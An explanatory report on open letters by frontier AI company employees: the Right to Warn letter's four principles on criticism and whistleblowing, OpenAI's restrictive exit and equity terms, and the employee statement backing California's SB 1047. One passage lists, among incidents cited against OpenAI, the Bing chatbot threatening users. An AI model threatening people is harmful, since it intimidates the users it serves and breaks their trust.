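# Letters with specific demands from employees of frontier AI companies

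## What stopped AI lab employees from speaking publicly before June 2024?

Since 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published open letters that make a few specific demands. Each demand names who should do what, such as a company removing a clause from its contracts or a governor signing a bill, so outsiders can later check whether it happened. On 4 June 2024, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (the Right to Warn letter), which asked AI companies to commit to four principles on criticism and the reporting of risks. On 9 September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of AI companies published a statement supporting SB 1047, a California bill on the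 safety of the most expensive AI models. The legislature had already passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed it.

Before June 2024, an AI lab employee who wanted to speak publicly was bound by a confidentiality agreement and, at OpenAI, could expect a non-disparagement agreement on leaving. The only protection employees could look to was whistleblower laws, which mostly covered reports of illegal acts. AI workers had protested before, including Google employees who spoke out in 2021 after the company fired the co-leads of its Ethical AI team, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The signers of the June 2024 letter argued that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well their protective measures work, and that they have only weak obligations to share this information with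 governments and none to share it with civil society. If that is right, employees are among the few people who can tell the public when something is going wrong. Lawrence Lessig, the lawyer who represented the group without charge, told TIME that employees are "an important line of safety defense".

### Contracts and the law

A confidentiality agreement forbids a person to disclose a company's non-public information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted that such agreements are standard at many technology companies. They help keep valuable details, such as how a model was made, from rivals, but the problem is how much else they cover. The exit agreement that OpenAI (2024) gave to one departing employee defined proprietary information to include trade secrets and computer programs, but also strategies, forecasts, policies, operational procedures,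 staffing and practices. The employee needed written consent from the chief operating officer to disclose any of it. That definition covers the source code, but also the result of a failed safety test and the number of people the company assigns to safety work.

In mid-2023, OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment, a team meant to ensure that AI systems smarter than humans would act as humans intend. Only insiders could tell whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had been "struggling for compute" (Salib, 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). He didn't say how much the team had received. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that it was around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Leike's contract may have had nothing to do with his leaving out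 the figure, but confidentiality agreements cover this kind of fact.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism based entirely on public facts. It prevents someone from calling a company's published safety plan feeble, which a confidentiality agreement alone would allow. It also makes silence hard to interpret, because outsiders can't take a departing researcher's lack of criticism as even mild reassurance if the researcher may have signed away the right to complain.

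Whistleblower protection, a legal rule against punishing people for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, might have offered a way around these contracts. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the most important such rule for frontier AI staff was section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. According to a notice published by California State University, Dominguez Hills, the law protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a breach of a statute, rule or regulation, or unsafe conditions for the employees themselves. The protection applies only if they report it to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, a colleague with authority to investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry. The list does not include newspapers or the general public, so even an employee who had seen a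 crime would have had little protection for an open letter.

Suppose an engineer tests a model shortly before its release and concludes that it would give real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen. Managers look at the result and launch anyway. The launch is legal, because in the spring of 2024 no American law made a model's release depend on passing such a test. If the engineer writes to the state attorney general, section 1102.5 does not stop the company from firing them for it, because there is no violation to report. Giving the test result to a newspaper would also breach the engineer's confidentiality agreement. Resigning and saying only that the launch was reckless would be safer, unless the engineer signed a non-disparagement agreement on leaving. But if the company had told its customers that the model passed the test, the engineer could plausibly report a breach of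 consumer law, and section 1102.5 would apply. Protection depends on whether an existing law covers the company's conduct, regardless of how dangerous that conduct is.

In an article carried by The Markup, Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that internal safety rules required. Breaking a company's own rules is not necessarily illegal.

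Some laws already offered broader protection, but for other workers or other subjects. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and the Institute for Law & AI has pointed to it as a possible model for AI. California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, lets workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Protecting only reports of lawbreaking can still be defended, because a court can establish whether a law was broken, while a rule about danger has to protect sincere people who are mistaken. Kokotajlo conceded that some of those who were worried would "turn out to be wrong".

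### OpenAI's exit documents

In May 2024, the public learned how far a company could go with contracts alone. OpenAI had been losing safety staff for months. Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, who both worked on AI governance, had already left when Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team together, announced their departures on 14 May. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Sutskever left with a friendly message about the company's future. Leike at first posted only "I resigned", then set out his complaints on 17 May. The same day, the news site Vox published *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), which reported that people leaving OpenAI had to agree never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity. Vox published the documents themselves on 22 May.

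Equity is a share in a company's value, and startups use it to pay people they could not afford to pay in cash. OpenAI granted its staff units in a holding company, which they earned gradually as the units vested. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of the units vested on the first anniversary of the grant and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years. Employees generally think of vested equity as theirs, like salary they have already received. At OpenAI it could be worth millions of dollars, far more than their salary.

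The same agreement required a former employee to sign a general release of claims within 60 days of leaving, or the company would cancel all the units. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, and a new recruit who noticed the clause might reasonably have expected to sign no more than that. But the company supplied the form, and the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company".

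Departing employees received a contract headed "General Release" and an exit letter that repeated the 60-day rule. The contract included a promise not to sue, which covered retaliation claims and whistleblowing claims under state or federal law. It also required the employee to keep its terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. In addition to the confidentiality duties described above, the employee promised not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". This promise had no end date. If OpenAI could establish a breach of the agreement, it could recover the equity and its legal fees. Most disputes would go to private arbitration in San Francisco. In return, the employee kept the units that had already vested but received nothing new.

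The contract had exceptions. Departing employees could still, at least on paper, give information to any state or federal agency, and they kept those federal labour law protections for workers acting together that no contract can waive. But the contract barred them from taking concerns to the press, the public or former colleagues, and a regulator with no rule to enforce was a poor substitute for someone worried about a legal but dangerous product.

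Departing employees also faced a short deadline. The exit letter allowed 60 days, but the General Release became void unless the employee signed within seven, so anyone who wanted longer needed OpenAI's cooperation. Vox found two cases in which the company enforced the seven-day deadline. OpenAI refused one person who asked for another week to review the papers. When another asked for two, a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and added that OpenAI was doing things by the book. A week left little time to find an employment lawyer and have the lawyer read a 25-paragraph contract that refers to several others, and most people signed.

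One former employee who did not sign and hired a lawyer received a different threat. The new papers replaced the warning that he might lose his units with a notice that he could not take part in future "tender events or other liquidity opportunities" unless he signed. This was nearly as bad, because OpenAI was a private company whose units had no public market, and the holding company's agreement barred any transfer without its consent. The practical way to turn units into money was a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company arranges with chosen buyers. The agreement let the company's manager decide when a sale took place, at what price, and who could join in. CNBC reported that by the spring of 2024 OpenAI had held three tender offers in about three years. Former employees typically sold months after current ones, and in at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2 million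 each, compared with $10 million for current staff.

If OpenAI barred a former employee with $3 million in units from every tender offer, that person would still own $3 million on paper, and OpenAI could truthfully say it had taken nothing away. A threat to cancel units has most of its effect in the weeks after someone leaves, but the company can exclude a critic from every later tender offer. OpenAI's exit paperwork made participation depend on compliance with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI", which made it hard for former employees to plan. Another clause let the company buy out a former employee's units at fair market value at any time. Employees had been filing tax forms that put the fair market value of their grants at $0, so some asked whether OpenAI could take the units for nothing.

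OpenAI consistently said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity or forced a sale at $0, and that former employees had been able to sell at the same price as everyone else. That may well be true, but such a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. Lawyers differed on how unusual the arrangement was, mostly because they were discussing different parts of it. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray, who spoke to CNBC about the resale rules, thought OpenAI was "far from the only company" to use tough tactics. Staff at other private AI companies might therefore face similar control over sales, though the documents that came out in May 2024 were all OpenAI's.

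Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on 18 May and wrote that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that it dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before. Altman's signature is on the holding company's agreement of April 2023, and Kwon's is on the exit letter. A signature on a long legal document doesn't prove that the signer had read section 7.5(c). Fortune (2025) reported a court declaration in which Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew.

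On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing most of them from their non-disparagement agreements. The confidentiality agreements remained in force, section 1102.5 still had the same limits, and OpenAI still decided who could sell shares. Late that month a former employee wrote to ask whether the company would exclude people from tender offers "under any circumstances", and if so, which. He had not received a reply when the Right to Warn letter appeared.

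## What did the 2024 Right to Warn letter ask companies to do?

The Right to Warn letter asked "advanced AI companies" in general to commit to four principles. Each company would give up contracts that ban criticism over risks, set up an anonymous channel for reporting risks, allow open criticism, and not punish employees who publish confidential information after other routes have failed. These requests went further than OpenAI's promise in May to change its own exit papers, which bound no other company and left the confidentiality agreements in force.

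### The argument

Most of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is an argument for why companies should accept these principles. In outline, it runs:

1. AI poses serious risks, which range from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction.
2. AI companies hold information about these risks that the public lacks, and they have little duty to share it.
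3. They have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and special forms of corporate governance are not enough to change this, so the public can't count on all of them to volunteer what they know.
4. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, then, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
5. Confidentiality agreements, gaps in whistleblower law and fear of retaliation stop employees from doing so.
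6. The companies should therefore commit to removing the barriers that are in their power.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* supports its claim about risk largely with the companies' own words. Its footnotes quote OpenAI on operating as if the risks were existential, and Google DeepMind on models that might do harm "even without anyone intending so". A company could not reject that claim without contradicting its own publications. The footnotes also cite statements from two groups that often disagree about which dangers matter. More than 250 people in the community around FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, had signed a statement about harms such as biased medical algorithms, and more than 1,000 people had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. The argument depends only on there being some serious risk that the public can't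 see, so either group could accept it.

OpenAI's recent history is the best evidence for the third step. The board of its nonprofit parent was supposed to put safe development first. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) recounts that the board fired Sam Altman in 2023, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit, and within days Altman was back and most of the board was gone. Carroll Wainwright, a signer who had worked on OpenAI's alignment team, said his faith in the nonprofit structure had "significantly waned", according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

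The signers doubt that companies will volunteer information, yet they ask the same companies for a voluntary promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reproduces a post in which Jacob Hilton, one of the signers, explained the reasoning. His example was the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for testing models for dangerous abilities. He thought it thorough and well drafted, but the staff who apply it might get too little time to do the work properly, and they could then complain only to OpenAI. If employees can speak safely, outsiders have a way to learn that the company has broken one of its other promises. A promise not to punish critics is also easier to police than most, because an employee who is fired or sued will know it, while a company can cut a safety test short without anyone outside noticing.

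### The four principles

The letter does not define its main terms, but one signer, William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February 2024, defined them in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it, and confidential information as anything non-public about a company. Trade secrets were the much smaller part of that information that would help another organisation copy the company's systems. His definitions do not bind the other signers, but without some distinction between confidential information and trade secrets, it is hard to tell what the letter's principles would allow.

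The first principle asks companies not to make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk-related concerns, and not to respond to such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". The ban on enforcement covers contracts that former employees have already signed. "Hindering" is broader than cancelling. It would cover a company that lets a critic keep their shares but excludes them from every tender offer, which OpenAI had not yet ruled out doing. The principle protects only risk-related opinions and public facts, so it does not cover disclosing confidential information or complaining about pay or a bad manager. Saunders's commentary quotes a version without the words "for risk-related concerns", so the signers may at some point have considered protecting all criticism.

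Outsiders can check whether a company follows this principle by reading its contracts, but only if someone is free to show them. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017, said that after the company released him from his non-disparagement agreement, he was still barred from acknowledging that it had existed, so he asked the company for permission before saying anything in public. Some former employees received an email in which OpenAI said that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which Mowshowitz pointed out is weaker than revoking it.

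Under the second principle, a company would give employees a "verifiably anonymous" way to report risks to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Saunders interpreted this as letting employees share any confidential information relevant to a concern, including trade secrets, because the independent organisation would have a duty to protect what it received. The process would shield employees from managers and involve someone with no stake in the company's reputation. Saunders gave the example of a hypothetical company, AICorp, that sends each report simultaneously to every board member, to an official at a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission where the matter falls within its remit, and to a technical specialist at a government body that has expertise but no regulatory powers. His example of a bad process was a phone line to a single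 board member who can identify the caller and suppress anything embarrassing.

An outsider could find out whether a company has such a process and who receives the reports, but would struggle to tell whether it is anonymous. Saunders hoped the independent organisation would have enough standing to announce, without giving details, that it had received several concerns and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly on some issue. The signers did not suggest an organisation for this role or say who would pay for it.

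The third principle begins with the letter's vaguest request, support for "a culture of open criticism". Mowshowitz thought the first three principles should be uncontroversial, but wished everyone "good luck" with this one. The principle also asks companies to let employees take risk-related concerns to the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected. This would loosen the confidentiality agreements themselves. Under Saunders's definitions, an employee could discuss much of what OpenAI's exit agreement treated as proprietary, if it related to a risk. Jan Leike, for example, could have revealed what share of OpenAI's computing power the Superalignment team received, since the figure would not help a rival to build anything. OpenAI might answer that how it divides its computing power is a commercial secret,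 and American law does protect a wider range of trade secrets than Saunders's definition. The letter does not specify who would settle such a dispute.

Saunders's examples of failure under this principle include faults by both companies and employees. AICorp invites staff to post frankly about its safety work each month, then quietly reprimands those who post anything negative. An employee named Eve uses the same posts to attack her manager over matters unrelated to the company's systems. To check compliance, an outsider could look for current employees who criticise the company under their own names and keep their jobs. Finding none would be a bad sign but not proof of a violation, because the employees might be satisfied.

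The fourth principle is a promise not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". If the company has an adequate anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees must use it first and may go public only if it fails. Without such a process, they may go public straight away. In both cases they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

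Employees hold back because they fear "being fired and sued for damages", as Hilton put it. The condition gives companies a reason to build a good internal process, because they can then require employees to use it before going to the press. Saunders thought that employees would never need to go public if the other processes were fair and responsive. Without that option, he argued, companies would have an incentive to design processes that keep everything quiet.

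The signers did not explain who judges whether a process is adequate or has failed. It is also unclear how the fourth principle fits with the third. Under the third, an employee seems free to reveal confidential information at once if it is not a trade secret, such as the size of a safety team. Under the fourth, the employee would have to use the anonymous process first. Saunders's commentary suggests that the fourth principle adds protection mainly for trade secrets, but the letter's wording covers confidential information in general.

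Outsiders can see whether a company sues or dismisses someone who went public, but may not be able to tell why. For example, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He has said that the official reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers, but that the company also told him he was fired, rather than just warned, because he had sent the board a memo about weak security.

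### One concern from start to finish

If the company had accepted all four principles, the engineer with the worrying pathogen test would submit a report on the result through the anonymous process. The report would go to every board member, a regulator and an outside body that employs biologists. Under its own rules, the company would have 30 days, as in Saunders's example, to explain how it will deal with the concern.

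The board might postpone the launch, or the biologists might find that the engineer designed the test badly and that the model only repeats what is in textbooks. Either way, the matter can end there without press coverage. If 30 days pass without a reply, the engineer can talk to a reporter. They might disclose that the model failed a biological safety test and that the company ignored a report about it, but leave out the name of the pathogen, the test questions and how the model works. The company could not fire or sue them for this. The engineer would not have had this protection if they had posted everything online on the first day, including the design details. If the company had no adequate process for raising concerns, they could have gone to the reporter immediately.

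The letter offers little help if the company replies on day 29 that it has considered the test and will launch anyway. The engineer may think the process failed even though the board thinks it worked. A 30-day wait is also too long if the launch is next week. If only three people ran the test, the board can probably guess who reported it, however good the software is.

### Who signed

Thirteen people signed the letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of them did so anonymously.

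| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. Daniel Kokotajlo said in a New York Times report, carried by the NZ Herald, that they feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI company to sign by name. He had less to fear than someone with a complaint, since he wrote that he had nothing to warn about at DeepMind or at Anthropic, where he used to work. He added that he particularly wanted to show that the letter was not just about OpenAI. Without his signature and that of Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, the letter would have looked like a dispute between OpenAI and its staff.

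The pattern of names fits the signers' claim that people inside OpenAI were afraid to speak. But readers could not tell what the anonymous signers worked on or how senior they were, and Mowshowitz noted that the OpenAI signers were a small percentage of its past and present staff. No current Anthropic employee and no one from Meta signed openly. Most of the named signers had backgrounds in safety, alignment or governance, so the letter gives little idea of what people who build and sell products thought. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the best-known people to leave OpenAI that spring, did not sign.

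Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2021, organised the group. According to Gazetteer SF, Lawrence Lessig offered Kokotajlo his services after the Vox story, and Kokotajlo then recommended him to others who got in touch and felt the same way. Lessig said the former employees still worried about liability if they spoke out, even after Altman's apology.

Three computer scientists endorsed the letter: Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Hinton had left Google the year before to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Russell, a professor at Berkeley, called the letter "quite brave and effective, particularly as it's coming from the inside" in The Drum's *AI researchers with ties to OpenAI and Google speak up* (2024). He thought it would make it harder for OpenAI to tell governments to trust its experts.

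### First replies and the leak objection

OpenAI's first reply neither accepted nor rejected any of the principles. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The company also pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and to a new Safety and Security Committee, which board members and its own safety leaders ran. AIWI dates the hotline to April 2024, so it already existed when the signers asked for an anonymous process. In the replies that reporters quoted, OpenAI did not claim that hotline reports went to a regulator or an independent organisation, which the second principle requires. In Kelly's *OpenAI insiders' open letter warns of 'serious risks'*, Ziegler told CNN that it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously OpenAI took its commitments. He wanted employees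 to be able to speak out "in targeted ways". A Google spokesman declined to comment to the New York Times. Verma and Tiku's *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* reported that neither Google nor Anthropic immediately answered the Washington Post.

Much of the press focused more on the dangers than on the letter's four requests. In a PBS segment by Bennett and Hudgins the next day, the anchor asked what the signers knew about human extinction that everyone else didn't. His guest, an NPR reporter, spoke mainly about OpenAI's pursuit of profit and didn't discuss the requests. Platformer complained that the signers offered few details and said little about what safe development would look like. It found only one specific allegation, Kokotajlo's claim about Microsoft's tests in India, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer also acknowledged that confidentiality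 agreements might explain the lack of detail.

Kokotajlo made that defence harder to use. When questioned on a New York Times podcast, he said his confidentiality agreement made examples "tricky", but also that people could understand the dangers of advanced AI from public information. If so, it is less obvious why the public needs warnings from employees. Hilton's version of the argument avoids this problem, because even if the general danger is public knowledge, only insiders know whether a particular company skipped a test it had promised to run.

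The most serious criticism came from Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who cared about the same risks. He agreed that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form, but he thought the letter would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information whenever they judged it necessary. Such disclosures could be dangerous even if well meant. He would have accepted a narrower request to protect discussion of risk that didn't reveal confidential material.

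Achiam also argued that the letter would damage trust inside the companies. Researchers had been free for years to say in public that AI might cause a catastrophe, and the heads of the companies had supported this even though it didn't obviously serve their interests. In return, he said, the one thing researchers must not do was share confidential information. If safety researchers announced that they might go public whenever they felt morally obliged to, the people building products would stop inviting them to meetings. The researchers would then know less about what was going on and have less chance to prevent a bad launch.

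Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who had not signed, replied that her colleagues invited her into discussions of upcoming launches to hear her ethical concerns. They knew she might delay or stop a launch, but they trusted her to be reasonable. This is a good answer to the claim that product teams avoid anyone who might obstruct them, but a weaker one to the worry about leaks, because Askell was describing objections she raised inside the company. Achiam was making a prediction and gave no example of a team that had shut someone out for this reason.

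Under the fourth principle, employees must use an adequate reporting process if one exists, and they must not reveal more than they need to. The signers' case against the charge of carte blanche rests on these conditions. Saunders gave an example of bad behaviour in which Eve posts a rant that includes intellectual property without first trying AICorp's anonymous process. Achiam's narrower request would also have done little to help the engineer with the pathogen test, because the test result is itself confidential. But his criticism was more accurate for the companies as they were in June 2024, because where no adequate process existed, the letter let employees go straight to the public and left them to judge which risks were serious enough.

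Mowshowitz took a position between the two sides. He did not think the letter asked for carte blanche, but he thought the fourth principle went too far, because leaks would do a lot of damage and no company could credibly promise not to retaliate for them. He distinguished between being fired, losing equity and being sued, and thought it highly reasonable to ask at least that companies not sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm. Beyond that, he preferred to keep the rule against leaking and rely on people to break it in an extreme case and accept the consequences. This would keep frivolous leaks rare, but each necessary warning would depend on someone being willing to lose their career.

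### What the signers left out

A company could have accepted all four of the letter's principles and gone on training and selling the same models, though with a greater risk that its staff would criticise it in public. The letter does not ask companies to pause their work, obtain a licence, pass a safety test before releasing a model, or publish more about their systems. It sets no deadline and makes no request to a government, although the signers described the lack of government oversight as the root of the problem.

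Several signatories wanted more than the letter asked for. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that AI needed a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure" in place of a few private companies racing in secret. Saunders (2024) went beyond the letter in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, which he gave to a Senate subcommittee on 17 September with the letter attached as an appendix. He asked for a law requiring outside testing of AI models before and after release, with the results shared, and supported an independent body to oversee the companies. He also asked for a clear point of contact for employees with concerns and legal protection for those who use it, so that they would no longer depend on a company's promise.

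## What did employees ask for when they backed California's SB 1047?

They asked California to enact SB 1047, a bill written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 had been addressed to companies, which were free to ignore it. In August and September, some of its signers and many people who had not signed it wrote to politicians, who already had the full text of the bill. The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August and the Senate a day later, and Governor Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it.

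### The bill that reached the governor

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed most of its duties on developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further, also counted as a developer if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the operation thresholds, but the dollar minimums would have remained. A start-up that built a model from scratch for $20 million would have had no duties as a developer, even if the model was dangerous.

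The bill was about "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

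SB 1047 required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the company would test for critical harm, including harm from versions that other people had modified, and be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. The company had to follow the protocol, publish a copy with redactions to protect trade secrets, confidential information and public safety, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. Breaking an internal safety rule, as Kokotajlo said had happened in India, would have been illegal if the rule was part of the protocol for a covered model.

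Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, a senior officer would sign an annual statement, and the developer would have 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident.

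The Attorney General could sue over violations. Large fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the fine would be at most $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one. For other violations, the Attorney General could still ask a court to order the company to comply.

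Section 22607 contained the whistleblower protection. Lawmakers widened it in the summer of 2024, after the Right to Warn letter appeared. A developer could not prevent an employee from giving information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against them for doing so. The employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules, or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The quoted clause closed the gap in section 1102.5. The engineer with the pathogen test could have sent the result to the Attorney General without first finding a law that the launch had broken, and the confidentiality agreement could not have prevented it.

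### Saunders and Kokotajlo answer OpenAI

On 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly vote, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener. The letter, signed by Jason Kwon, supported the goal of safe development but argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. The next day two of the June signers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both chambers. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) asked for SB 1047 to become law and went through their former employer's objections.

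Kwon mainly argued that biological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security. He wrote that the federal government has the specialists, and that states trying to hire their own would spread a small pool of experts too thin. Saunders and Kokotajlo called the federal efforts "woefully inadequate" because they neither protected whistleblowers nor stopped a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Kwon's own examples somewhat support their case. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, but as he described them, none would have required companies to test anything. One backed the new US AI Safety Institute, another gave researchers better access to AI resources, and the third dealt with education and the workforce.

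He also warned against a "patchwork of state laws". Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that leaders in Congress had said they would not pass meaningful AI regulation, and that if they ever did, the federal law could override California's. SB 1047 did give way to federal law where they conflicted. But Saunders and Kokotajlo did not address his worry that several states would write different rules in the meantime.

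Kwon also warned that companies and engineers would leave. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from California, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". Saunders and Kokotajlo thought this fear "contrived". OpenAI had said the same about the EU's AI Act, they wrote, and no exodus had followed. The bill would also apply to anyone doing business in California, so a company would gain nothing by moving. That answers Lofgren's concern about companies incorporating elsewhere, but a company could still choose not to release a model in California.

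Their strongest argument was that OpenAI and other developers had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements, in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. SB 1047 would make them show that they were keeping those commitments. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo called OpenAI's opposition "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022", which was to use voluntary commitments as a template for legislation. Kwon also cited the White House commitments, but as a sign that federal efforts were already under way.

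Saunders and Kokotajlo also cited OpenAI's exit contracts, the tests in India, a security breach at the company, the dismissal of a colleague who had raised security concerns, and the Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, which had threatened users. They accepted that none of this had caused a catastrophe, which they attributed to truly dangerous systems not existing yet. The list is a good reason to distrust voluntary promises, but it is weaker evidence for this bill, which would not obviously have prevented most of the incidents.

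OpenAI's public response did not address these points. A few days later, a spokesperson gave Fortune much the same statement the company had made about the June letter. Wiener replied to Kwon that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly true. Kwon did object to the powers of California's Attorney General and of a new state board, but his complaint was that a state would hold them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, couldn't find anything in the bill that OpenAI said it would not want the federal government to do.

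The two former employees cited Anthropic as a better example. Anthropic had objected to an earlier version of the bill, partly because it would have let the Attorney General sue for negligence before any disaster had happened. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that Wiener then replaced criminal penalties for lying to the government with civil ones and dropped a proposed regulatory body, although the final text still created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, without specifying which, but still backed the amended bill.

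### The employee statement of 9 September

The second letter, the SB 1047 employee statement, was shorter and had far more signers. By then only Newsom's decision remained, and the signers asked him only to sign the bill. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, they believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as easier access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also considered it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies to test for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place.

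The claim about feasibility gains the most from coming from employees, because people who work at the companies are well placed to judge whether a company can test a model for dangers such as biological weapons before release. Critics did question whether such testing was feasible. Danielle Fong, chief executive of an energy company, told Newsom that it was impossible to simulate everything a model can do. That is true, but the bill demanded only reasonable care in testing for a short list of disasters.

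Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported that 113 current and former employees had signed by publication. Axios reported around 120, and a later release by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024), said more than 120. Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that 37 of the signers worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. They made up about a third of the 113 and far outnumbered the five current employees who had signed in June, though some signers again withheld their names.

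Some of the signers were senior, including Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, head of legal at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, also signed, as did Jan Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders, all formerly of OpenAI. Unlike the 37, who put their jobs at some risk, these six were not publicly contradicting a current employer that opposed the bill. Musk supported it, Anthropic leaned towards it, and the other four had already left Google or OpenAI.

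### Signing up to every clause

The employees could keep their statement short because they asked Newsom to sign a specific bill. SB 1047 already set out the $500 million threshold, the 72-hour deadline and the list of people who may receive a whistleblower's report. A general request to regulate AI responsibly would have let Newsom decide what that meant. Anyone could also check whether he did what the employees asked, since he had until the end of September to sign the bill.

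Signers could not endorse only the clauses they liked, and Newsom could not rewrite the bill at that stage. A researcher who cared mainly about protecting whistleblowers was also asking for CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, and for a rule requiring cloud providers to collect the payment details and IP addresses of customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model.

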